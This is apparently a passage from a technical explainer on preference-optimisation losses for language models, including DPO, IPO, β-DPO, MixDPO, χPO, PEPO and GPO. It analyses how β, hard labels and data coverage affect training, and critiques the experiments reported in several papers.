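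They attribute most of the bias to the reference model, though. Even with β at 1, the policy's odds are the vote's odds multiplied by the reference odds, so they match the vote only if the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. If it makes y2 four times as likely as y1, a 70% vote for y1 leaves y1 with a probability of 37%. If it gives y1 no probability at all, no finite reward can raise y1's probability above zero. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another measure from the same family, the f-divergences, doesn't remove this bias.

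Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities, using Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all the probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length cause this, which seems likely. In the earlier training example, the short necklace answer had a log-probability of −50 and the long one −300, so the odds favor the short answer by e^250 to 1. No gap in the table above would noticeably change those odds.

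But this comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because almost no user will ever see either of those exact texts. Users notice how often the model gives short and long answers, which depends on the total probability of thousands of different texts. A model can write short and long answers equally often even when the odds between two particular texts are e^250.

The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose is to replace the KL penalty with −log π(y | x), so that the developer maximises

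average of [ r(x, y) − log π(y | x) ]

The algebra behind DPO applies again, with β set to 1 and a reference model that gives every text the same probability. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r), so the odds between two answers are exp(r1 − r2), which equals p/(1−p). The average of −log π over the policy's own answers is its entropy, a measure of how varied those answers are. Xiao and colleagues derive a differential equation that any regulariser that produces these odds must satisfy, and show that −log π is the only solution, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

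A reference model that gives every text the same probability is a bad starting point for writing English, because almost all strings of tokens are gibberish. When the researchers trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. Lower perplexity usually indicates more natural text. Their conditional version therefore applies the new term only where the reference probability is above a threshold, α, and keeps the log ratio to the reference model everywhere else. They tested thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. Whole answers almost never have probabilities that high, so the threshold presumably applies to individual tokens.

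The conditional version brought the policy closer to the reward model's preferences, as measured by the KL divergence between the two on pairs of generated answers. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B with α at 0.3, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B in the best setting. But for Llama, the entropy, which the researchers use to measure variety, also fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new term is meant to raise it, and the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on probable answers. The method needs more testing before anyone relies on it to protect variety.

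The experiments also can't show how much β contributes to collapse. Xiao and colleagues varied β by dividing the reward by it and keeping the penalty's weight at 1. They then compared the policy with the divided reward, so a smaller β made both the policy's target and the standard for judging it more extreme. They used reinforcement learning with PPO throughout and left a DPO version for future work.

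They add that β might help when the reward model is poorly calibrated, since dividing by β rescales its log-odds. This is true, but Xiao and colleagues say that reward models typically overfit their comparisons, and correcting overconfident log-odds would take a β above 1. A common setting of 0.1 instead multiplies them by ten, which makes the overconfidence worse.

### What β does when every label is 1

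With a hard label, the target Δ is infinite for every β, so β no longer determines where the optimum is. It still affects the gradient with respect to Δ, which has size βσ(−βΔ). This is β/2 at the start of training, so a larger β gives a larger initial gradient. A larger β also makes the weight σ(−βΔ) shrink faster as Δ grows. The weight falls to about 0.05 at Δ = 30 when β = 0.1, but at Δ = 6 when β = 0.5.

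How far the policy actually moves then depends on when training stops. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that a pair stops having any effect once its gradient falls below some tolerance, t, which stands in for the noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to t and solving for Δ gives

Δ at stopping = log(β/t − 1)/β, if β is greater than 2t

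If β is smaller than 2t, the gradient is below the tolerance t from the start and the policy never leaves the reference model. Otherwise, training stops when σ(βΔ) = 1 − t/β, which is where a soft label of 1 − t/β would have put the policy. So although the developer recorded the label as certain, the result is the same as training with a lower confidence that nobody chose.

The next table applies the formula with t at 0.0006, which is close to Kruzhilov's estimate for one set of runs.

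| β | Δ at stopping | Equivalent soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | none (no movement) |
| 0.002 | 424 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.9988 |

As β increases, the policy's movement away from the reference model first rises and then falls, peaking when β is about 4.6 times the tolerance. Kruzhilov found this pattern when training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 with plain stochastic gradient descent and five random seeds for each main setting. The policy hardly moved at β = 0.0005, and its final KL from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. The first gradients were proportional to β, to within about 2%, over a twentyfold range.

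The fit is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but not for the exact values of Δ in the table, because Kruzhilov adjusted the curve's height to the data. The peak lies far below the values of β that most developers use. Between 0.05 and 5, the range that Rafailov and colleagues tried, the curve slopes downwards, so a smaller β means a larger move. Most developers also train with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step and so offset much of β's effect on the size of the gradient. Kruzhilov still saw training stall under AdamW, but only at very small β.

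The two effects explain why researchers describe β in contradictory ways. *Se-DPO* (2026), which varies β from token to token, describes a smaller β as letting the model move further from the reference model. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which uses a language model to assess each pair and assign its β before training, associates a larger β with stronger updates. The *SP^2DPO* description fits the start of training, when raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the gradient from a pair five times as large. The *Se-DPO* description fits the end of training. If p is 0.7 and training continues to the optimum, the same increase in β makes the total movement one-fifth as large.

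Stopping time also makes the training loss hard to interpret. The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a run with β = 0.1 and a gap of 10 has the same loss on a pair as a run with β = 0.5 and a gap of 2. Kruzhilov reports pairs of runs with nearly identical loss curves but a several-fold difference in KL from the reference model. The paper proposes a rescaled loss with the same optimum, in which β no longer multiplies the gradient. This lets a developer change β without changing the effective learning rate, but a hard label still has no finite optimum.

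### Changing β for each batch

If the right β depends on the data, a fixed value will be wrong for some of it. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *β-DPO* with two versions of Anthropic's HH dataset. In the "low gap" version, both answers came from the original data and were often similar in quality. In the "high gap" version, they replaced the rejected answers with ones written by a small fine-tuned model, Pythia-2.8B. They measured win rate as how often GPT-4 judged a trained model's answer better than the preferred answer in the dataset. For Pythia-1.4B on the low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%, but on the high-gap data a higher β helped.

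Their method therefore recalculates β for every batch of training pairs:

β = β₀ × [1 + α × (M − M₀)]

Here β₀ is the usual value, typically 0.1, and M is the average margin in the batch, which comes from the policy and takes no extra computation. M₀ is a running average of M, and α sets how much β changes when M differs from M₀. With α at 0.5, a batch whose average margin is 1 above the running average gets a β of 0.15, and one whose average margin is 1 below gets 0.05. The method also filters the data, keeping 80% of each batch and favouring pairs with margins near the average.

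On the ordinary HH data, GPT-4's verdicts were as follows.

| Win rate (%) | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.19 | 51.51 |
| Changing β only | 27.15 | 55.19 |
| Filtering only | 29.03 | 53.42 |
| Both (β-DPO) | 30.18 | 57.07 |

The small model gained more from filtering than from changing β, while the reverse was true for the larger model. The method also raised Llama-3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, from 40.4% to 43.4%. These gains are useful for a method that adds almost no overhead, but the models are from 2024 or earlier and the largest has 8 billion parameters.

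β-DPO tunes training and does not model the rater. The margin M comes from the policy's current opinion of a pair, and no vote enters the formula. A large margin could mean that one answer is much better, that the raters were very consistent or that the policy has overfitted the pair, and the rule raises β in all three cases. Its direction is also questionable as a treatment of uncertain labels. Raters are likely to disagree more about two similar answers, and there the rule tends to lower β. If the label were soft, this could compensate for a low κ. With a hard label, a lower β lets the policy move *further* on exactly those pairs, provided that training runs for long enough.

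In their filter, Wu and colleagues treat a strongly negative margin as a hint that the label is an error. But a correctly recorded vote from one of the three raters who like the long necklace answer could produce the same margin, making the filter more likely to drop that vote.

A rater model most naturally implies a separate β for each pair, but Wu and colleagues found that their rule for setting β did worse per pair than per batch. When 40% of the data was high-gap, plain DPO had a win rate of 29.2%, the per-batch rule 34.9% and the per-pair rule 16.8%. They attribute this to outliers, which receive extreme values of β that make their margins even more extreme. The problem comes from computing β from the policy's own margins, so it need not affect a β computed from votes. Geometric averaging, for instance, multiplies the margin by 2p − 1, which amounts to a per-pair β that depends only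 on the label.

### Treating β as a property of raters

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, do start from a model of the rater. They borrow it from economics, where "mixed logit" models let people differ in how sensitive they are to, say, the price of a train ticket. In MixDPO, β is that sensitivity, and each comparison involves a random draw from a distribution of possible values. The loss for a pair is

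−log( average of σ(βΔ) over the distribution of β )

The developer trains the distribution's parameters alongside the policy. Imai and colleagues tried a log-normal distribution, for which they approximated the average with 16 random draws, and a gamma distribution, for which they derived a formula. Both distributions started with an average β of about 0.1. The log-normal version took 2% longer to train than DPO, and the gamma version took about 10% longer.

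With a fixed penalty weight, a spread in β is a spread in the ratio κ, so MixDPO describes raters who differ only in consistency. Since β is always positive, every rater in the model is more likely than not to choose the answer with the higher reward. The model cannot represent a rater who truly likes long answers. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality and leave out disagreement about what quality is.

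Variation in β across raters doesn't protect minority answers either. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, which averages 0.1, and 70% of raters prefer y1. With β fixed at 0.1, the prediction reaches 0.7 at a gap of 8.47. With the varied β, the average prediction at that gap is only 0.68, because the sigmoid flattens out and the sensitive raters raise the average less than the insensitive ones lower it. The policy has to move to a gap of 9.7 to reach 0.7, which makes the minority answer about three times rarer than with the fixed β.

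Imai and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, using GPT-4-Turbo to compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. Their main result comes from PRISM, a dataset with more than 1,500 annotators that was built to capture differences in values. For Pythia, the win rate rose from 51.1% with DPO to 62.3% with the gamma version, a gain of 11.2 points. The complete results in the paper's appendix show a smaller gain in the same setting, 5.3 points, with DPO at 58.7% and the gamma version at 64.0%. A fixed log-normal distribution reached 63.5%, so it is unclear how much is gained by learning the distribution during training rather than fixing it.

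On Anthropic's HH dataset, the gamma version was clearly worse than DPO. With Pythia its win rate was 58.2%, compared with 69.3% for DPO, and with Llama it was 54.9%, compared with 71.6%. The paper predicts smaller gains on HH because its annotators and prompts are less varied, but that doesn't explain a loss of 11 to 17 points. The paper also tested DPO only with β fixed at 0.1, so some of the gains on PRISM may come from a better average β rather than the spread in β.

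Imai and colleagues also report that MixDPO increased the average difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers for every demographic group they examined in PRISM. They take this as a sign that MixDPO preserves the preferences of subgroups. But a wider spread in β pushes the policy further on every pair, as in the example above, and this alone could increase the difference for all groups.

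They also propose the learned variance of β as a measure of how much a dataset's raters differ. It fell quickly on HH and stayed higher on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a cross-cultural dataset, as one would expect. However, the average β also fell on HH, and a smaller average usually comes with a smaller variance even if the relative spread is unchanged. The scale of β is also tied to the scale of Δ, which the policy learns at the same time, so the variance may partly reflect how the model fits the data. Separating this effect from differences between raters would require repeated votes on the same pairs.

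## What happens when every label is treated as certain?

Azar and colleagues' central argument against DPO is that a hard label sets an infinite target. If everybody prefers y1 to y2, the reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model must be infinite, and the optimal policy never produces y2, whatever the value of β.

An infinite target for the gap might be acceptable if everyone preferred y1, but the developer usually has only one vote. Suppose 80% of raters prefer y1. The correct target for the gap is then 13.9 with β at 0.1, and 0.139 with β at 10, which would barely move the policy. Treating one rater's vote as certain makes both targets infinite, and one time in five that vote favors y2. Adding a few votes only partly helps, because a unanimous vote still gives an infinite target. Three raters will agree unanimously 52% of the time, and ten will all choose y1 in about 11% of cases.

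The two-stage route has the same optimum in theory, but it seems to overfit less. Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitting in the reward model. Infinite rewards would minimise the loss, but developers regularise the reward model, so its rewards stay finite. If the reward gap stops at 3, which corresponds to a preference probability of 95%, the target log-ratio gap in the second stage is 3/β. That is 30 when β is 0.1 and 3 when β is 1, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

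Stopping a DPO run at a margin of 3 would produce the same gaps, so the advantage comes from how developers train reward models rather than from the algebra. This explanation is plausible, but Azar and colleagues didn't train a reward model to test it.

### The three-answer experiments

They did test DPO itself, on problems small enough to solve almost exactly. There was no prompt and only three possible answers, so the policy consisted of three adjustable numbers converted into probabilities. Each run lasted 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, drawing nine comparisons from the dataset at each step, and they repeated every setting with 10 random seeds.

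The first dataset, D1, has one comparison for each pair: y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y1 beats y3. At every value of β that Azar and colleagues tried, DPO converged to a policy that always gives y1. Their own loss, IPO, kept the policy near the reference model when the penalty was strong enough. Three single comparisons can also form a cycle, but they set that case aside.

In the second experiment, one answer never wins, and Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove its probability to 0, again at every β. They consider this less disruptive than the first result but much more common, because a small dataset drawn from a huge space of possible answers will contain many that appear once and lose. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, every rejected answer is one that never wins.

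The dataset printed for this experiment, D3, can't produce the reported result. In it, y1 beats y2 and y2 beats y1, but y3 never appears. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of y1 and y2, so minimizing it doesn't push y3's probability to 0. The paper describes only the pair y1–y3 as unobserved, which suggests that the printed list is missing a comparison in which y3 lost to y2. With that comparison included, the reported result follows from the loss.

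These runs also repeated each pair far more often than language model training does. With nine comparisons per step, the policy was trained on each of D1's three pairs about 54,000 times over 18,000 steps. Adam also enlarges small gradients, so the policy keeps changing after it would have nearly stopped under plain gradient descent. The experiments therefore confirm where the DPO loss eventually takes the policy, but they don't show how far the policy would move in that direction in a realistic run.

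### One very lopsided pair

The wider problem is that the log-odds rise steeply as a probability approaches 1, and certainty is the extreme case. Azar and colleagues illustrate this problem with four answers and the following preferences.

| Chance that the row beats the column | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y2 | 0.01 | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
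| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – |

The natural choice is y4, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. With β at 0.1, IPO chose y4 but DPO chose y1, which loses to both y3 and y4. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 probability, which they say heavily skews the preference towards y1.

That explanation is incomplete. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the policy with the lowest DPO loss ranks the answers by their average win rate. This is 75% for y4 and 50% for y1, so DPO should choose y4 too. The 0.99 can put y1 ahead of y4, but only if the pair y1 and y2 appears about 22 times as often as each of the other pairs. The paper doesn't report how often each pair was sampled, so it is unclear what produced the result.

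### Lowest loss, wrong answers

Azar and colleagues worried about what happens to the rejected answer. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show that the preferred answer can also end up with almost no probability. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair, that every label is hard, and that the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. Under these assumptions, a policy reaches the lowest possible DPO loss if it gives every rejected answer a probability of zero and every preferred answer a probability above zero. The size of the preferred answers' probabilities doesn't affect this minimum, so the policy can put almost all its probability on answers that appear nowhere in the data.

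Here are two policies for a problem with three answers. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 0.1.

| | y1, preferred | y2, rejected | y3, not in the data | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
| Policy B | 0.001 | 10⁻¹² | 0.999 | 0.119 |

Policy B writes the preferred answer once in a thousand attempts and has a quarter of the loss. Fisch and colleagues add that β can slow convergence to such a policy but can't prevent it.

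They argue that their assumptions are closer to reality than they look, since most pairs have a single label and the model has far more parameters than the dataset has pairs. This is fair for hard labels, but the theorem only describes which policies have the lowest loss, not which of them training will find. With one parameter per answer and a single pair, each gradient step raises the parameter for y1, lowers the one for y2 by the same amount and leaves y3's unchanged. Training that starts from the reference model would therefore end with the probability of y1 near 1, not at a policy like B.

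Shared parameters change this, as Fisch and colleagues show with a model that picks every word independently from the same distribution. Suppose its vocabulary is "choose", "silver" and "gold", and it produces two-word answers, each with probability 1/9 at the start. The rater prefers "choose silver" to "choose gold". Both answers contain "choose", so training can widen the gap only by making "silver" more probable and "gold" less.

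| Log-ratio gap | "choose silver" | "silver silver" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 16% | 44% |
| 6 | 4.5% | 90% |

The preferred answer gains probability at first, then loses it to an answer that nobody has rated. Fisch and colleagues prove that in models of this kind, training keeps lowering an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability. The probability moves towards an answer that repeats the word most characteristic of the preferred one. The decline is faster when the two answers in a pair are similar, so stopping early enough to protect similar pairs leaves the model undertrained on the others.

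A soft label wouldn't necessarily prevent this. With p at 0.7 and β at 0.1, the target gap is 8.47, and "choose silver" has fallen to 1.4% by the time the gap is that large. Real language models have other ways to widen a gap because they take word order and context into account, but they also share parameters between answers.

### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues propose bringing the reward model back without bringing back reinforcement learning. The developer trains a reward model on the preference pairs, scores both answers in each pair, and trains the policy to match the difference in scores:

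loss = (r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) − βΔ)²

The target for Δ is the reward gap divided by β, which is finite because the reward model's outputs are finite. This is called distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. If the training pairs cover every prompt and every possible answer, the policy that minimises this loss is also the best policy for that reward model under the KL penalty. The reward model scores the answers once, before training, so the rest of the process is nearly the same as DPO.

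A reward model can itself be wrong, so a pessimistic version of the method uses several. On each batch, it matches the policy to whichever reward model is closest to it. It also adds a penalty, KL(πref ‖ π), for giving low probability to answers the reference model would write.

They tested these methods in 2024 on summaries of Reddit posts, using PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. One reward model, the "oracle", relabelled all the pairs and later scored the trained policies. They then chose training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The oracle favours longer summaries, so the sets in which shorter ones usually won were the hardest to learn from.

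When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. Adding the pessimistic penalty to ordinary DPO, without distillation, did not improve on the distillation methods.

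The five-model version succeeded partly because Fisch and colleagues knew in advance that length was the problem and trained each reward model on data with a different length bias. When they instead built the group from checkpoints of one training run, they saw no gain. The experiment also tests the theory only indirectly, because it varies the bias in the data rather than the certainty of the labels.

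Without an artificial bias, the gains were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the five-model version beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Against DPO directly, the five-model version won 49.7% to 46.9%, while the version that distilled one reward model tied at 48.2% each.

### Why both probabilities can fall

Many researchers have watched the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers fall together during DPO training. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, offer an explanation based on what the loss leaves out. The objective behind DPO has a KL penalty that covers all possible answers. They replace it with a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset, which for a single pair means maximising

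average reward − β × [ π(y1) log(π(y1)/πref(y1)) + π(y2) log(π(y2)/πref(y2)) ]

At the optimum, the policy can't gain by shifting a little probability from one answer to another. An extra sliver of probability on y1 is worth r(y1) − β[log(π(y1)/πref(y1)) + 1], where the part in brackets comes from differentiating the penalty. The same formula applies to y2, and both must equal a common value, v. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

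r(y1) − r(y2) = βΔ

This is the equation that leads to the DPO loss, so the loss is the same whether the penalty covers every answer or only the two in the data.

The two objectives have very different best policies, though. An answer outside the dataset carries no penalty, so a sliver of probability on it is worth its full reward, and v must be at least as high as the best of those rewards. Rearranging the formula for an answer y in the dataset gives

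log(π(y)/πref(y)) = (r(y) − v)/β − 1

If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as y's, the right-hand side is −1 or less. The policy then gives y at most 37% of its reference probability, whether or not the rater preferred it. Such an answer nearly always exists, because the dataset usually contains only two of the huge number of possible answers to a prompt.

In the necklace example, the short answer has a reward of 0.847, the long answer has a reward of 0, and an unseen answer has a reward of 1, with β set to 1. The short answer falls to 32% of its reference probability and the long one to 14%. The ratio of these figures is seven to three, which matches a soft label of 0.7, so the DPO loss is at its minimum even though both answers have become much less likely.

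Asadi and colleagues present this as a hint at the underlying cause, and a claim of about that strength is justified. The DPO loss contains no information about the reward of the unseen answer, so it can't move the policy towards that answer. Explaining why training so often lowers both probabilities requires looking at gradients and shared parameters.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) suggests one reason why training pushes probabilities down. The loss uses logarithms of probabilities, which change faster when the probabilities are low. Raising a probability from 0.10 to 0.19 adds 0.64 to its logarithm, while lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 subtracts 2.3. Lowering the rejected answer's probability therefore widens the gap faster than raising the preferred answer's, and it can come to dominate training. If the preferred answer's probability falls too, the lost probability must go to answers outside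 the data.

C2-DPO, the method that Asadi and colleagues propose, adds a second condition to the loss. In its simplest form, the changes in the two log-probabilities should add up to zero, so a gap of 8 has to come from a rise of 4 and a fall of 4. In practice they add a penalty to the DPO loss:

λ × [ log(π(y1)/πref(y1)) + log(π(y2)/πref(y2)) ]²

If the two log-probabilities fall by 2 and 10, the gap is also 8, but the penalty is 144λ. The penalty is calculated from numbers that DPO already computes. Asadi and colleagues prove that when the condition holds exactly, the preferred answer becomes more probable than under the reference model and the rejected one less probable. They also report better scores than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. The condition controls the direction in which each probability moves but not how far it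 moves, and with a hard label the DPO part of the loss still keeps falling as the gap grows.

### What holds DPO back in practice

Hard labels don't make β irrelevant, because changing it still affects the trained model. Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback at several values of β, drew 32 answers to each test prompt and estimated the KL divergence from the reference model. Larger values of β led to smaller divergences. Fisch and colleagues tried values of β between 0.01 and 100 and found that the best one depended on the length bias in the data, which couldn't happen if every β led to the same policy.

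The main reason is that training stops. Fisch and colleagues' runs of 10,000 steps of 16 pairs trained the policy on each pair about five times, compared with 54,000 times in the three-answer experiment. By Kruzhilov's formula, a hard label at β = 0.1 then acts roughly like a soft label of 0.994, which is still much too confident for a pair on which raters split eight to two.

Shared parameters also make a perfect fit harder, particularly when noisy labels on similar pairs conflict. Asadi and colleagues add that DPO gives a model little incentive to move probability to answers very different from those in the data, so an explicit penalty for doing so may be unnecessary.

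The infinite target is best understood as the direction in which training pushes the policy. More training on the same hard labels will therefore eventually do harm, and β alone won't prevent it. Label smoothing, which replaces the 1 with something like 0.95, would at least make the target finite.

### Poor coverage is a separate problem

A policy can also go wrong because the data don't cover the answers it ends up writing. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) calls this overoptimisation and distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting. In the three-answer experiment, D1 compared every possible pair, so coverage was complete and the damage came from treating single votes as certain. Huang and colleagues construct a case where DPO fails even when the labels are perfect.

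In one version, there are four possible answers and ten comparisons, each between two answers drawn from the reference model. Two of the answers are rare, and there is a 12% chance that neither appears in the data. The policy can express only two reward functions. Both give the safe answer 0.5 and the common bad answer 0, but one gives the first rare answer 1 and the second 0, while the other reverses these values. If neither rare answer appears, the data fit both functions equally well, and DPO may learn the wrong one. With β at 0.1, the outcome is as follows.

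| | True reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare good answer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Rare bad answer | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Common bad answer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |
| Average true reward | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO puts 94% of its probability on a worthless answer that no rater has seen, and its average reward is a tenth of the reference model's. Soft labels wouldn't help, because raters choose the safe answer over the common bad one 62% of the time and both reward functions predict exactly 62%. Even an infinite number of votes on that pair couldn't distinguish the two functions. Both answers in the data have also become less probable, which is another way the falling probabilities described above can arise.

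The last column shows χPO, the method Huang and colleagues propose. It keeps the DPO loss but calculates the margin from z + log z instead of log z, where z is the ratio π(y | x)/πref(y | x). This corresponds to adding a second penalty, the χ²-divergence, which grows much faster than KL when the policy makes a rare answer common. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the KL penalty alone allows a policy to make an answer up to about 22,000 times more probable than under πref. Under χPO the limit is roughly 11 times, so a mistake about a rare answer does limited harm.

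A larger β would also restrain DPO, but it would limit the probability of the safe answer as well. In this example, DPO's best average reward at any β is about 0.34. Huang and colleagues show that DPO falls further behind χPO as the dataset grows and the rare answers become rarer.

χPO has a general guarantee that depends on a policy's coverage coefficient, which is the average of π/πref over the policy's own answers. A policy that always gives the safe answer has a coefficient of 2, and one that always gives a rare answer has a coefficient of 20. The number of comparisons χPO needs to do about as well as a given policy grows with that policy's coefficient, while the number DPO needs grows with the largest coefficient of any policy it might learn. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset.

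The z + log z change doesn't help with labels treated as certain, because the logarithm of the rejected answer's ratio can still fall without limit. To handle these labels, χPO separately caps the margin, and a pair whose margin exceeds the cap stops affecting training.

Developers often break the assumption that the reference model wrote the data. The answers in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and nobody outside OpenAI can look up the probabilities GPT-4 gave them. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this situation, PEPO, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. PEPO divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the model on each. To generate an answer, it scores each candidate by the lowest probability that any of the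 resulting versions of the model gives it, after an adjustment that puts the probabilities on a common scale. An answer to which only one version gives a high probability, perhaps because of a quirk in its data, therefore gets a low score. Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to χPO's without knowing where the answers came from, but only when the policy can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently.

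Their experiments with DPO show the damage on more recent models. They measured how often the trained model beat its starting point on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes through the data and then dropped significantly for every base model they tried. Stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't solve this, because other checkpoints from the same run were better. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off if it used enough subsets.

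| Win rate against the starting model (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1 | 87.2 |
| χPO | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO with an added supervised loss | 69.7 | 72.4 |

These figures come from each method's best epoch, and the standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is real on this test. However, PEPO must run several versions of the model whenever it writes an answer. It also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so it suits only the last stage of training.

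Either problem could have caused the drop in DPO's win rate, because each further pass both moves the policy towards answers that the data don't cover and widens the gaps on the same hard labels. PEPO's success doesn't identify the cause either, because its theory addresses both problems. PEPO combines several versions and also shifts the sigmoid so that k wins in n comparisons count as k out of n + 2, which turns ten wins out of ten into 83%. In the experiments, Barla and colleagues set this shift by hand and found that its size made little difference within the range they tried. This suggests that most of the benefit came from combining the versions, but separating the two causes would require running DPO on the same pairs with many votes per pair instead of one.

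## How do other loss functions differ, and how far does each push?

DPO has an infinite target for hard labels because of one ingredient, the logistic function −log σ(z), which keeps falling however large z becomes. A function with another shape can give even a hard label a finite target. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, describe a family of such losses, GPO, in which the loss for a pair is

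f(βΔ)

Here y1 is the preferred answer and f is a convex function, meaning its slope never decreases from left to right. The function must also slope downwards at zero, so that training starts by widening the gap.

| f(z), where z = βΔ | Name of the function | Preference method |
|---|---|---|
| log(1 + e^−z), the same as −log σ(z) | logistic | DPO |
| (z − 1)² | squared | IPO |
| max(0, 1 − z) | hinge | SLiC |
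| e^−z | exponential | none in 2024 |
| max(0, 1 − z)² | truncated squared | none in 2024 |

These functions come from older work on training programs to sort examples into two classes. Predicting which of two answers a rater will choose is one such problem. Tang and colleagues also list the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^z)², although it isn't convex. It flattens out when the policy ranks a pair badly wrong, so it is less sensitive to wrong labels.

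The hinge row is GPO's simplified version of the original method, SLiC-HF. As Liu and colleagues describe it, SLiC-HF has no reference model. Its hinge term is zero once log π(y1) exceeds log π(y2) by a margin δ, and a second term raises the probability of a known good answer. The GPO version compares the probabilities of both answers with those under the reference model and leaves out the second term.

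### The reward model behind each loss

Tang and colleagues prove that every loss in the family has a two-stage equivalent. Fitting a reward model by minimising f(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)) and then finding the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty gives the same policy as minimising f(βΔ) directly. Azar and colleagues' proof for DPO also applies to these losses, with the same limits, because it doesn't depend on the logistic function.

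Choosing f therefore means choosing how to turn votes into rewards. If ten raters split seven to three and the developer trains on all ten votes, the best reward gap is 0.847 with the logistic function, 0.4 with the squared function and 1 with the hinge. The squared function gives 2p − 1. The hinge gives 1 for any majority short of unanimity, so six votes in ten produce the same gap as nine.

### Deriving IPO

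Azar and colleagues reached the squared loss by another route, which starts from preference probabilities instead of rewards. Write p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′. Their general objective, ΨPO, is to maximise

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − τ KL(π ‖ πref)

where the policy writes y, and y′ comes from μ, the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. Ψ (psi) can be any function that never decreases, and τ is the strength parameter.

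If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) is r(y) − r(y′). The average of r(y′) doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective reduces to the old two-stage one, which has the same best policy as DPO. The infinite targets arise because the log-odds have no upper limit. Azar and colleagues instead set Ψ(q) = q, the identity function, and called the result identity preference optimisation (IPO).

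Let w(y) be the average probability that y beats an answer drawn from μ. IPO then maximises the average of w(y) minus τ times the KL. This has the same form as the objective behind DPO, with w in place of the reward and τ in place of β, so the same algebra gives the best policy:

π*(y) = πref(y) exp(w(y)/τ) / Z

Taking logarithms for two answers and subtracting removes Z:

Δ* = (w(y1) − w(y2))/τ

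A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the target gap Δ* can never exceed 1/τ. Raising an answer's win rate from 0.98 to 0.99 increases Δ* as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. With τ at 0.1, both add 0.1. The derivation doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model.

A developer could now train the policy by minimising the average, over pairs y and y′ drawn from μ, of

(Δ − (w(y) − w(y′))/τ)²

This is zero at π*, and Azar and colleagues prove that it has no other minimum if μ and πref cover the same answers. But nobody knows the win rates, and measuring them would take many comparisons per answer. IPO replaces their difference with the label I, which is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y′:

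(Δ − I/τ)²

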